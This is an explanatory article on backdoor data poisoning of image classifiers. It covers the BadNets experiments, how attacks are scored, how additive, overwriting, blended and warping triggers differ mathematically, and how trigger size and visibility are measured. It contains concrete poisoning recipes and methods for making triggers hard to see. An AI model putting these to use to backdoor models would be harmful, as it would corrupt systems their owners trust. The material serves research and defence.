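# Backdoor triggers that add to an image and triggers that overwrite pixels: how form and size change the attack and the theory

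## What is a backdoor trigger, and how is an attack scored?

A backdoor attack plants a hidden rule in a machine-learning model during training. When an input carries a particular mark, called the trigger, the model gives the answer the attacker chose. On all other inputs, it behaves as its owner expects. In the best-studied case, the model is an image classifier, a neural network that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, and the trigger is a small visual change such as a coloured square in a corner. Classifiers learn from thousands or millions of labelled examples, often collected from sources nobody has vetted. Attackers usually plant the backdoor by adding doctored examples to this training data, which researchers call data poisoning.

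### One poisoned dataset, start to finish

CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark, has 50,000 small colour training photographs, with 5,000 in each of ten classes such as birds, trucks and frogs. Suppose an attacker wants to be able to make a classifier trained on these photographs label any picture "bird". They pick 500 photographs at random from the other nine classes, replace a 3×3 block of pixels in the corner of each with a fixed black-and-white pattern, change the labels to "bird", and put the pictures back with the 49,500 unaltered ones.

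The victim then trains a network in the ordinary way, adjusting its weights step by step to reduce the loss, a measure of how badly its predictions miss the labels. The network must still recognise trucks, because untouched trucks keep the label "truck", but recognising the truck in a stamped picture doesn't help it predict the label "bird". The 500 or so stamped pictures all share the square, so the easiest way to reduce the loss on them is to learn that the square means "bird". Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, add that the standard training method gives more weight to examples the model currently gets wrong, so a few mislabelled pictures can influence training more than their number would suggest.

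The trained model classifies a clean picture of a truck correctly, but it classifies a truck picture with the square on it as "bird", even if that picture was not in its training data. An owner who tests the model on clean pictures sees nothing odd, because none of them contains the square.

The poisoned fraction, written φ, is the share of the training set that carries the trigger. Here it is 500/50,000, or 1%. If the attacker had kept the originals and added 500 stamped copies, φ would be 500/50,500, which is almost the same. The difference is larger at high fractions, where adding a stamped copy of every image gives φ = 50%, not 100%. Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, tabulated the settings of nineteen attack papers, whose poisoned fractions ranged from 0.5% to 50%. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in a different *SoK* review, examined 183 papers on backdoor defences and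 found that 1% and 5% were the most common choices.

### Where the idea came from

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, credits the first backdoor poisoning attack to Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*. *BadNets* examines the risk of outsourcing training. Training a large network took weeks of computing, so many users paid a cloud service to do it or downloaded a ready-made model. In the scenario the paper studies, a user sends the training data and a specified architecture to a dishonest trainer, who returns the weights. The user checks the model's accuracy on private held-out examples and accepts the model only if the accuracy is high enough.

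The fixed architecture makes this harder, because the user would notice if the trainer added a second network to detect the trigger and a final layer to override the answer when the trigger appears. The trainer therefore has to fit the trigger detector into the weights of the network the user asked for. Gu and colleagues did so by poisoning the training set.

The first tests used MNIST, a collection of greyscale handwritten digits. One trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, and the other was a small pattern of bright pixels in the same place. That corner is dark in every clean image, so no ordinary digit could set off the backdoor. The single-pixel tests covered all 90 attacks that make the model read one digit i as a different digit j. Error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points over the 0.5% of a network without the backdoor, and in some runs it fell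 slightly. The model gave triggered digits a label other than the attacker's at most 0.09% of the time. Another attack made the model read each triggered digit as the next one up, with 0.48% error on clean images and 0.56% on triggered ones.

These results are very good, but the setting was very easy, since a bright pixel where no clean image has one is about as easy to learn as a feature can be. The experiments also poisoned large fractions of the training data (10%, 33% and 50%). As the fraction grew, clean error rose and triggered error fell. In some runs, Gu and colleagues had to change training settings such as the step size to get training to converge. A dishonest trainer can change those settings, but someone who only contributes images to a dataset can't, and most later work assumes this weaker attacker.

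The traffic-sign experiments were closer to a real threat. The network located signs in photographs taken from a car and classified them as stop signs, speed-limit signs or warning signs. The triggers were images of stickers about the size of a Post-it note. Gu and colleagues pasted them digitally onto the signs, scaling each sticker in proportion to its sign.

| Model | Average clean accuracy | Clean accuracy on speed-limit signs | Triggered stop signs read as speed limits |
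|---|---|---|---|
| Honest network | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

All three attacks worked, but the bomb model lost 12 points of accuracy on clean speed-limit signs. The averages hide this loss, though a user who checked accuracy class by class might well have become suspicious. The group also stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model classified the sign as a speed limit with 95% confidence. This shows that the digital trigger can carry over to a physical one, but a test on one sign can't show how reliably.

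The last test measured whether the backdoor survives when a user retrains the final layers of the poisoned American network on clean Swedish signs. The retrained model scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on triggered ones, compared with 72.7% and 70.2% for a model retrained from an unpoisoned network. The backdoor still had an effect, but a much weaker one than before retraining. The 25% drop in the paper's abstract appears only when the attackers amplify 20-fold the neurons that respond to the trigger, which also lowers clean accuracy somewhat.

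### Two goals, two scores

A backdoor is useless to the attacker unless it produces the behavior they want when the trigger is present. The model must also behave normally when the trigger is absent, because otherwise it won't be deployed or the backdoor will be caught.

Clean accuracy, which measures the second goal, is the share of trigger-free test inputs that the poisoned model labels correctly. It means little without the accuracy of the same network trained on clean data, because the attacker cares about the difference between the two.

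Attack success rate measures the first. Write f for the poisoned model, T for the operation that applies the trigger, t for the attacker's target label and y for an input's true label. Turner and colleagues define the rate as

Pr[ f(T(x)) = t | y ≠ t ],

the probability that a triggered input gets the target label, given that it did not belong to the target class to begin with.

Suppose we test the bird attack on 10,000 pictures, 1,000 per class. Without the square, the poisoned model classifies 9,300 correctly, so its clean accuracy is 93.0%. A network trained without poisoned data classifies 9,340 correctly, so poisoning lowered accuracy by 0.4 percentage points. We then put the square on the 9,000 pictures that are not birds. The model classifies 8,730 of them as birds, so the attack success rate is 8,730/9,000 = 97.0%.

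Leaving out the real birds changes the attack success rate. If a trigger has no effect, a model might still mistake 90 of the 9,000 other pictures for birds and recognise 930 of the 1,000 real ones. The attack success rate would then be 90/9,000, or 1.0%, without the real birds and 1,020/10,000, or 10.2%, with them. *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data* (2022) also excludes images of the target class, but not every paper states such an exclusion, so it is worth checking for one when the reported rates are low.

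Some work, such as *BackdoorBench* (2024), a public benchmark for attacks and defences, also reports a third score called robust accuracy, the share of triggered inputs that still get their correct label. In the bird example, 270 of the 9,000 triggered pictures did not get the target label. If the model labels 240 of those correctly, robust accuracy is 240/9,000, or 2.7%, and the other 30 get some other wrong label. Robust accuracy can therefore show when a defence lowers attack success without restoring the correct labels.

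In their 2025 review, Abad and colleagues found that about 65% of defence papers at AI conferences and 80% at security conferences reported the attack success rate, but only 48% and 39% reported clean accuracy. Both scores are needed because a defence can stop every attack while ruining the model's accuracy on clean inputs.

### Dirty labels and clean labels

Anyone who looks at the 500 pictures in the bird attack can see trucks and frogs labeled "bird". Poisoning that changes labels to the target is called dirty-label poisoning, and a person can catch it. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted examples and used it to rank 50,000 training images by how suspicious they looked. The training set included 100 images with the trigger and a false label, and about 20 of them ranked among the 300 most suspicious.

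In clean-label poisoning, every doctored picture keeps its correct label, so the attacker stamps the square only on pictures that really are birds. This fails if the pictures are otherwise unchanged, because the network can already classify them by the bird and learns little about the square. When Turner and colleagues restricted the BadNets attack in this way, only one target class passed 50% attack success, even at 25% poisoning. (That must mean 25% of the target class, which makes up a tenth of the data.) They then distorted the bird pictures slightly before stamping them. The birds were still plain to a person but hard for a network to recognise, so the square became useful for classifying the pictures.

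Clean-label attacks are generally weaker than dirty-label ones. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) says they need a higher poisoned fraction and still reach a lower success rate. NIST also says they typically need more poisoned samples, but considers them the more realistic threat because in many systems someone other than the attacker assigns the labels. In a clean-label attack, φ can't exceed the target class's share of the data, which is 1% when there are a hundred equal classes. Comparing clean-label and dirty-label results at the same φ can therefore mislead, because the clean-label attack may have already poisoned every image in the target class.

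### Why this is not an adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to see, so that a model misclassifies it. The altered image can look much like one containing a backdoor trigger. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that makes a model misclassify most images it is added to.

In the 2019 journal version of *BadNets*, Gu, Liu and colleagues point out that adversarial examples exploit an honestly trained network, whereas a backdoor requires a maliciously trained one. An adversarial attacker changes only the test input and has to search for a pattern that happens to work. A backdoor attacker can choose almost any pattern, because intervening in training gives the pattern its effect.

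Testing a network without a backdoor on the same marked images shows how many errors the trigger causes on its own. Gu and colleagues report this comparison for a variant of the traffic-sign attack in which the yellow square is meant to cause any wrong label. Adding the square reduced the clean network's accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%, presumably because it covers part of the sign. The backdoored network's accuracy on images with the square was 1.3%.

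### Images as vectors

Theoretical work on triggers treats an image as a vector, an ordered list of numbers. An MNIST digit is 28 by 28 pixels, so it becomes a list of 784 brightness values. A change to the image is another list of the same length, showing how much each value changed.

A norm measures the size of such a change as a single number. The L0 norm, which is not strictly a norm despite its name, counts how many values changed. The L2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single value. For the change (3, −4, 0), these norms are 2, 5 and 4.

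The variance of a pixel measures how widely its brightness spreads around the average. The covariance of two pixels measures whether their brightness rises and falls together, as it usually does for neighbouring pixels in a photograph. The covariance matrix C holds the variance of every pixel and the covariance of every pair. For any direction, given by a vector v of length 1, the variance of the data along it is vᵀCv. If two neighbouring pixels each have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.9, the variance is 1.9 along the direction in which both brighten equally and 0.1 along the direction in which one brightens as the other darkens by the same amount. Clean images vary little along the second direction, so a trigger that changes an image along it stands out. The corner pixel of an MNIST digit is the extreme case, with no variance. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and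 colleagues, 2026) makes such low-variance directions central to its theory of backdoors.

### Two forms of trigger

An added trigger shifts every image by the same vector. A trigger that overwrites pixels replaces them with a fixed pattern, so the change depends on what the original pixels were and differs between images.

Papers often blur the distinction between triggers that add to an image and triggers that overwrite pixels. The BadNets stickers cover what lies under them, yet Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, define the trigger as a constant shift and name BadNets among the attacks in the scenario they study. Flynn and colleagues give the size of a sticker on a stop sign as their example of a limit on the attacker, then analyse a vector added to the input. But experiments often use patches. BadNets is still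 among the attacks that defence papers test most, and Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Trigger Detection and Lightweight Model Repair Based Backdoor Defense*, argue that patches matter most in the physical world, where distance, camera angle and lighting can destroy a fainter trigger. A theorem about a fixed shift does not automatically cover patches, because a white sticker changes a black sign far more than a white one, and no single added vector describes both changes.

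## What is the difference between adding a trigger and overwriting pixels?

An added trigger is a fixed vector η, which the attacker adds to each image x:

T(x) = x + η.

Some papers write η as αv, where v is a direction of length 1 and α is the strength, so that the same trigger can be made stronger or weaker. *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (Barni, Kallas and Tondi, 2019) uses triggers of this kind. For the handwritten digits in MNIST, the trigger is a ramp that gets steadily brighter from left to right. On the usual scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), a ramp of strength 40 adds 20 to a pixel halfway across the image and 40 to one at the right edge. The digits have a nearly uniform dark background, where a slow gradient is hard for a person to see but easy for a network to detect. In photographs of traffic signs, textures masked the ramp, so the paper uses a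 sine wave instead, which adds faint vertical stripes.

The sum x + η can leave the range of valid pixel values. On a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white, a pixel at 0.9 can't go up by 0.5, so software clips the result, replacing anything above 1 with 1 and anything below 0 with 0. *MM-BD* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022), a paper on detecting backdoors, includes clipping in its definition of an added trigger. The formula in Barni and colleagues' paper omits it, but the limit still applies, since a ramp can't brighten a pen stroke that is already white. If η adds a positive amount ηᵢ to pixel i, the actual change is the smaller of ηᵢ and 1 − xᵢ. So even with an added trigger, the change depends on the image at the pixels that are clipped. A faint trigger pushes few pixels past the limit unless many start out close to it.

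Overwriting needs a pattern p and a mask m, which is a list of ones and zeros marking the pixels to replace:

T(x) = (1 − m)⊙x + m⊙p,

where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Where the mask is 1, the original pixel drops out and the pattern's value takes its place. Where the mask is 0, the original pixel survives. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) gives this formula for BadNets, and *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) spells out the same rule pixel by pixel. The result never needs clipping, because every value in it comes from either a valid image or a valid pattern.

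### Overwriting as an addition that depends on the image

Multiplying out the overwriting formula gives x − m⊙x + m⊙p, which is the same as

T(x) = x + m⊙(p − x).

Overwriting a pixel adds the difference between the pattern's value and the pixel's original value. Suppose the same pixel is 0.1 in a dark image and 0.9 in a light one. Overwriting it with white, which has a value of 1, raises the dark pixel by 0.9 and the light pixel by 0.1. Adding 0.5 raises the dark pixel by 0.5. The light pixel would reach 1.4, but clipping limits it to 1, so it rises by only 0.1.

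The figure of 0.5 is not arbitrary. Across these two images the pixel averages 0.5, and white is 0.5 above that average. Write μ for the average clean image, and the change splits into two parts:

m⊙(p − x) = m⊙(p − μ) − m⊙(x − μ).

The part m⊙(p − μ) is the same for every image, so it is an ordinary added trigger. The part m⊙(x − μ) is how this image differs from the average under the patch, and overwriting removes it. For the dark pixel the sum is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, and for the light one it is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. Overwriting a patch therefore adds a trigger and removes all the variation beneath it.

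The removal's share of the change depends on the pattern. If a covered pixel has mean μ and variance σ² across clean images, the average squared change is (p − μ)² + σ². In the example this is 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41, and the removal accounts for 39% of it. For a pixel with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.25, which is roughly right for CIFAR-10 photographs, a white patch gives 0.25 + 0.0625, and the removal accounts for 20%. If the patch is painted in the average grey, the fixed part is zero and the removal accounts for the whole change. The matching added trigger would do nothing, but the patch still leaves a flat grey square that a network could learn to recognise.

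*Universal Post-Training Reverse-Engineering Defense Against Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls the changes made by a patch sample-dependent. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* calls most attacks, evidently including BadNets, sample-agnostic, meaning that they use the same trigger for every image. Both descriptions fit BadNets, because its pattern stays the same while the change it makes varies from image to image.

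### Blending

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, attacked face recognition with blended triggers. A blended trigger is a weighted average of the image and a pattern. Write λ for the opacity, the weight on the pattern:

T(x) = (1 − λ)x + λp.

At an opacity of 0.2, the blended image is four parts face and one part pattern. Chen and colleagues used a Hello Kitty cartoon and an image of random noise as patterns. A low opacity makes the pattern hard for anyone inspecting the training data to notice, but blending changes every pixel, which an attacker can't do in front of a camera. For attacks through a camera, they instead overwrote pixels by pasting a picture of glasses onto the face, leaving the face visible wherever the picture was transparent. Someone wearing the real glasses could then set off the backdoor.

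They also combined the two methods by blending only inside the outline of the glasses:

T(x) = (1 − λm)⊙x + λm⊙p = x + λm⊙(p − x).

This is ordinary blending if the mask covers the whole image, and overwriting if the opacity is 1. One of their attacks used glasses at an opacity of 0.2 in the poisoned training images and fully opaque glasses in the test images. With purple sunglasses of medium size, 57 poisoned images in a training set of around 600,000 were enough for a success rate above 90%.

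The formula also shows that blending makes λ times the change that overwriting makes. Lowering the opacity makes the trigger fainter but no more like an added trigger, because the fixed part and the removal of variation shrink by the same factor. Even a faint blended pattern reduces the contrast of the picture underneath. At an opacity of 0.2, pixels that were 0.8 apart end up 0.64 apart.

### Erasure, repetition and strength

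The two pixels from the earlier example show how the forms differ in practice:

| Trigger | Dark pixel (0.1) | Light pixel (0.9) | Both pixels after a second application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrite with 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Add 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.20 and 1 |
| Add 0.5 and clip | 0.6 | 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Blend with 1 at opacity 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.92 | 0.424 and 0.936 |

Overwriting erases what was under the patch. If a dark pixel of 0.1 and a light pixel of 0.9 are both set to 1, nobody can tell from the new values which was which. Adding a trigger without clipping loses no information, because anyone who knows the trigger can subtract it. Clipping can lose some of that information. Adding 0.5 and clipping at 1 changes the two pixels to 0.6 and 1, so they are 0.4 apart instead of 0.8, and adding 0.5 again makes them identical. A small patch usually erases very little of the image. For example,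 a 3×3 square covers 9 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image.

Overwriting also makes the covered pixels identical in every triggered image, so across those images they have zero variance and zero covariance with all the other pixels. An added trigger that never clips shifts the average image but doesn't change the covariance matrix. Blending is in between. It multiplies the variance of each covered pixel by (1 − λ)², which is 0.64 at an opacity of λ = 0.2.

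*Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* (Aseervatham, Kerzazi and Bennani, 2025) uses this loss of variance to find triggers. The defense trains a very simple network on the suspect data, assuming that such a network learns a trigger more readily than it learns real objects. It then takes the 20 images in each class that the network labels correctly with the most confidence. In the classes that look poisoned, it searches for pixels that strongly affect the prediction but hardly vary across these images. The method targets BadNets and blended triggers, both of which a single masked formula like Chen and colleagues' covers. The variance test would miss an added trigger that never clips, because such a trigger leaves the variation of every pixel intact.

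Pasting the same opaque patch in the same place a second time has no effect, whereas adding a trigger again moves each pixel another full step until it clips. Blending again moves each pixel part of the remaining distance to the pattern. An attacker can therefore strengthen an added trigger at test time without altering its shape. Barni and colleagues did this, training with a ramp of strength 30 and testing with strengths up to 80. To strengthen an opaque patch, the attacker has to enlarge it or pick a pattern with more contrast, and the network may not respond to the new patch as it did to the old one.

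Overwriting pixels is the natural way to model stickers and other physical triggers, while adding a trigger usually requires access to the digital file. Gao, Li and colleagues (2023) note in *Backdoor Attack with Sparse and Invisible Trigger* that most additive triggers also change nearly every pixel, which limits their use in the physical world.

### When the two forms produce the same image

If a covered pixel has the same value c in every image, overwriting it with p is identical to adding the constant p − c. This was true in the MNIST experiments of Gu and colleagues, where the corner was always dark. Setting a black corner pixel to white produces the same file as adding 1 to it, so these experiments are evidence about both forms. The equivalence doesn't hold for the traffic-sign experiments, because the stickers covered surfaces of varying colour and brightness.

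Clipping can also turn an added trigger into one that overwrites pixels, if the amount added is large enough. Turner and colleagues wanted a less visible version of the black-and-white BadNets pattern, so they added a fixed amount, the amplitude, where the pattern was white, subtracted it where the pattern was black, and clipped the result. At amplitudes of 16, 32 or 64 on the 0–255 scale, much of the original picture still shows through. At 255, every pixel in the square becomes fully black or fully white whatever its starting value, which produces the standard opaque patch. This works only if every colour value in the pattern is 0 or 255, because adding the same amount to a dark pixel and a light one can't turn both the same middle grey.

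Outside these special cases, the two forms behave similarly when the variance of the covered pixels, σ², is small compared with the squared difference between the pattern and the pixels' mean, (p − μ)². A white sticker that always lands on dark paint behaves almost like an added trigger, unlike one that lands on a random part of a street scene.

### Triggers that fit neither form

WaNet, an attack from 2021, stretches and bends each image slightly, so that every pixel takes its new value from a nearby point in the same image. According to the 2021 overview, this moves pixels around instead of laying an outside signal over them, so there is no pattern to paste and no fixed vector to add. The bending is the same for all images, but its effect depends on their content. A sharp edge shifts visibly when magnified, while a plain grey image would not change.

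Sample-specific triggers use a neural network to compute a separate change for each image. In SSBA, one of the attacks that Abad and colleagues tested in 2023, the network takes an image and a short text string chosen by the attacker, and hides the string in the image as a faint perturbation. Any trigger can be written as the image x plus some change, but here the change is a network's output and has no simple formula. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a general operator T(x; τ), where τ stands for the trigger's settings, and some theoretical work also treats the trigger as an arbitrary function.

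Patches don't always follow the simple formula either. The attacks in *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2020) vary the pattern and its location, so p and m change from image to image. The attacks still overwrite some pixels in each triggered image.

Another attack in the 2021 overview overwrites only part of each brightness value. Computers usually store the value as eight binary digits, and the attacker replaces the last digit with one from a hidden pattern. Where the pattern has a 1, a brightness of 100 becomes 101 and a brightness of 101 stays the same. As with a sticker, the change depends on the image, and repeating it has no effect. No value changes by more than 1 out of 255, so an overwriting trigger can be spread across the whole image and still be practically invisible. The attack reached 96.6% success on CIFAR-10 at a poisoned fraction of 4%.

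### How papers sort and name triggers

There is no standard classification of triggers, so the family assigned to Chen and colleagues' blended patterns or WaNet's warps varies by paper. *DeepSweep* (2020), a study of defences that predates WaNet, sorts triggers mainly by how they look, while some later papers focus more on how the attacker applies them.

| Source | Families | Blended patterns | WaNet |
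|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSweep* | local, global, invisible, semantic | global | – |
| Gao and colleagues | patch-based, additive | patch-based | additive |
| Li and colleagues | patch replacement, blending, additive, warping | blending | warping |
| Abbasi and colleagues | patch, blended or frequency, semantic, transformation | blended | transformation |

Semantic triggers are natural-looking features of a scene, such as a pair of glasses. Li and colleagues' scheme matches the arithmetic most closely. They also note that patch replacement is a special case of blending, as the masked formula shows. Gao and colleagues' two families are harder to justify mathematically, because warping adds no fixed vector. Their grouping makes more sense as a split between sparse, visible triggers and faint ones that cover the whole image. Abad and colleagues use the word "patch" even more loosely, listing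 WaNet and Barni and colleagues' additive signals in a table of attacks with patch triggers.

Much of the disagreement comes from taking "additive" to mean faint and "patch" to mean local. *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) does roughly this when it divides effective triggers into imperceptible additive perturbations and visible but innocent-looking objects. *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios* (2022) separates how a trigger is applied from how faint or local it is. Its added triggers include patterns that change pixels all over the image by 3/255 and small L-shaped and X-shaped marks that change a few pixels by 50/255. Its overwritten patches, one in a single colour and one of noise, form a separate group. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) sorts triggers into patches, blended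 patterns and "dynamic" triggers that depend on the input, although the change a patch makes also depends on the input.

The verb "add" causes further confusion. People say they add a sticker to a sign, and many authors write about BadNets in the same way. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026) describes the BadNets trigger as an opaque white patch and, two sentences later, as "the additive patch". *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) describes the blended attack as adding noise to the image, but its recipe mixes image and noise in a ratio of 8 to 2, which is blending at an opacity of 0.2.

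This loose wording does little harm in a description of an experiment, because the formula or code usually shows what the researchers did, but it matters more when it becomes an equation. Barni and colleagues wrote earlier backdoor attacks generally as x + v, though BadNets had pasted stickers over photographs. Mu, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, also list BadNets as an attack that works by "adding". To explain why adversarial examples for a backdoored model resemble triggered images, they prove a theorem about linear classifiers in which the trigger adds a predefined patch P to the input, giving x + P. This equation describes a patch on the black corner of an MNIST digit, but not one pasted over a photograph.

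## How is trigger size measured, and when does a trigger become hard to see?

Every kind of trigger has a setting that makes it stronger or weaker. For a patch it is the area, and for a blended pattern it is the opacity. For Barni and colleagues' stripes it is the amplitude of the sine wave, the most it brightens or darkens any pixel. For WaNet it is the warping strength, which controls how far the image bends. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) varied all four in *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks*, using patches from 2 to 24 pixels wide, whole-image patterns blended at opacities from 0.01 to 0.3, sine waves with amplitudes from 4 to 40 on the 0–255 scale, and warping strengths from 0.4 to 2.

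These settings work well for comparing a trigger with a weaker version of itself, but they have no common unit, so they can't show whether a patch 10 pixels wide is a bigger change than a sine wave of amplitude 20. Each setting also measures only part of the change. Area does not account for contrast, so a grey square and a white square of the same size count as equal even on a wall of the same grey, where the grey square changes nothing. Opacity does not account for how much the pattern differs from the image underneath.

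### A small patch against a faint change everywhere

Norms can be used to compare triggers that add to an image with triggers that overwrite pixels, because they measure the change T(x) − x, whatever produced it. A CIFAR-10 image has 32×32 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 1, which makes 3,072 values. A white 3×3 patch on a mid-grey area raises 27 of them from 0.5 to 1, so the change has an L2 norm of √(27 × 0.5²) ≈ 2.60. Adding 8/255 to every value, a barely noticeable brightening, gives a change with an L2 norm of √(3,072 × (8/255)²) ≈ 1.74.

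| Change to a 32×32 colour image | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| White 3×3 patch on mid-grey | 27 | 2.60 | 0.50 |
| White 3×3 patch on black | 27 | 5.20 | 1.00 |
| White 3×3 patch on white | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8/255 added everywhere | 3,072 | 1.74 | 0.03 |
| Sine wave of amplitude 20/255 | nearly 3,072 | 3.07 | 0.08 |

On mid-grey, the patch is over a hundred times smaller than the brightening by L0, about one and a half times as large by L2, and sixteen times as large by L∞. The L1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes, also makes the patch look small, at 13.5 against 96.4. (Papers don't all count L0 the same way. Gao and colleagues count pixels instead of colour values, so a 3×3 patch scores 9.)

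Many papers limit the attacker with a norm budget, a cap such as "no value may change by more than 8/255". The norm largely determines which form of trigger the attacker can use. An L∞ budget of 8/255 rules out a white patch on anything but near-white pixels. An L0 budget of 27 values rules out any change that covers the whole image. An L2 budget allows both forms, but a few large changes and many small ones can have the same L2 norm and may still affect a person or a network differently.

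A budget suits an added trigger well because, apart from clipping, the trigger has the same norm on every image. The norm of an overwritten patch depends on the pixels it covers. For the white 3×3 patch, the L2 norm ranges from 0 to 5.20. It is smaller than that of the 8/255 brightening on areas brighter than about 0.67 and larger on darker ones. A single number for a patch therefore has to be either a worst case or an average. With the mean of 0.5 and standard deviation of 0.25 assumed earlier for photographs, the root-mean-square L2 norm is √(27 × 0.3125) ≈ 2.90. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) measured the triggers of ten attacks on four datasets and report an L2 norm of 2.84 for BadNets on CIFAR-10.

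Image size also affects how triggers rank by L2 norm. A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 values, so adding 8/255 to all of them gives an L2 norm of 12.2, while a 3×3 patch on mid-grey still gives 2.60. This reverses the ranking, although the intensity of each change is the same at every pixel it affects.

### Scores that try to match the eye

The peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, comes from engineering work on image quality. It takes the average squared change per value (MSE) and puts it on a logarithmic scale:

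PSNR = 10 log₁₀(MAX² / MSE),

where MAX is the largest possible pixel value. Higher means closer to the original. For images of a given size, PSNR is just the L2 norm in other units, with 20 extra decibels (dB) for every tenfold reduction in the change. The white patch on mid-grey scores 26.6 dB and the 8/255 brightening 30.1 dB. *IU* (2026), an attack with a PSNR budget, describes its triggers at 26 to 34 dB as imperceptible, compared with about 19 dB for an earlier, visible one. But the BadNets triggers that Tajalli and colleagues measured also score about 26 dB, so a PSNR in that range doesn't guarantee that a trigger is hard to see.

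The structural similarity index, SSIM, compares two images through small windows. If μ and μ′ are the average brightness of a window before and after the change, σ² and σ′² its variance, and κ the covariance between the two versions, the score is

(2μμ′ + C₁)(2κ + C₂) / [(μ² + μ′² + C₁)(σ² + σ′² + C₂)],

where C₁ and C₂ are small constants that keep the division stable. Identical windows score 1. *3S-Attack* (2025) argues that SSIM matches human vision better than PSNR because it takes brightness, contrast and structure into account.

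Adding 8/255 to every value in a plain grey window leaves SSIM above 0.99, because only the average changes. Adding 8/255 to a random half of the values and subtracting it from the rest gives the same L0, L2 and L∞ norms, but SSIM falls to about 0.48 with the usual constants, because this adds speckle where there was no texture. If the window's brightness already varied with a standard deviation of 0.1, the same speckle would give an SSIM of about 0.96. Texture also helps hide changes from people. *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* (2025) shows that a blended Hello Kitty is easy to find on a plain white background and much harder on a complicated one.

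LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) passes both images through a network already trained to recognise objects. According to the formula in *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (2025), it averages the weighted squared differences between the network's internal responses over positions in the image, then sums them over layers. Identical images score 0. SSIM also averages over positions, so both scores can understate how visible a glaring patch is when the rest of the image is unchanged.

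Studies of adversarial examples suggest that norms measure visibility poorly. In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) collected people's ratings of altered images and report that L0, L2 and L∞ do not correlate with them. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that a slight rotation or shift is almost impossible to notice but can have a large norm, because every edge moves onto different pixels. This applies to WaNet, which warps the image. On CIFAR-10, Tajalli and colleagues measured nearly the same L∞ norm for WaNet's warps and the blended triggers (0.173 and 0.191), but SSIM scores of 0.978 and 0.784.

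The evidence on perceptual scores is mixed. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) tested how large a change has to be before people just notice it, and neither SSIM nor distances between network responses matched people's answers. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020), LPIPS based on AlexNet had a correlation of 0.94 with human perception. The changes in that study included small pixel perturbations, compression effects, warps and recolouring, all of which tend to spread over the image, so the result may not carry over to a patch in one corner.

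There is also no agreed score at which a trigger counts as hard to see. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) counts SSIM scores above 0.49 as high, and BadNets, blended and WaNet triggers all score above that. Only the Input-Aware attack, which generates a different trigger for each image, visibly distorts the image, with SSIM below 0.03.

### Three ways to hide a trigger

Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, reasoned that people are good at spotting something foreign in an image but bad at noticing slight warping, so they used a warp as the trigger. They placed a k×k grid of control points over the image and gave each point a random displacement, scaled so that the average size was the warping strength s. They interpolated smoothly between the points and kept the warp from reaching past the image's edges, because that would leave a suspicious black border. They judged the effect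 almost invisible when k was below 6 and s below 0.75, and used k = 4 and s = 0.5 in their attacks.

ISSBA, called SSBA in some papers, is the attack mentioned earlier that hides a text string in each image. In *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, Li, Li and colleagues (2020) trained one network to hide the string and another to read it back. The training objective penalises the hiding network for the L2 size of the change, its LPIPS score, and anything that lets a third network, the critic, detect the change. Because these penalties set no hard limit, a single pixel value can still change a lot. On ImageNet photographs, the trigger's L∞ norm was 83 out of 255.

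The same experiments show that a trigger can score well on these measures and still be visible. One comparison attack blended a 20×20 white square with a cross-line into the corner at an opacity of 0.1. As the blending formula predicts, this cut the L∞ norm to a tenth of the opaque version's, from 236 to 23, and raised the PSNR by 20 dB, from 25.6 to 45.8. ISSBA's PSNR was 27.2 dB. The faded square was the stealthiest trigger tested by both measures, but the paper calls it still quite obvious, especially on dark backgrounds.

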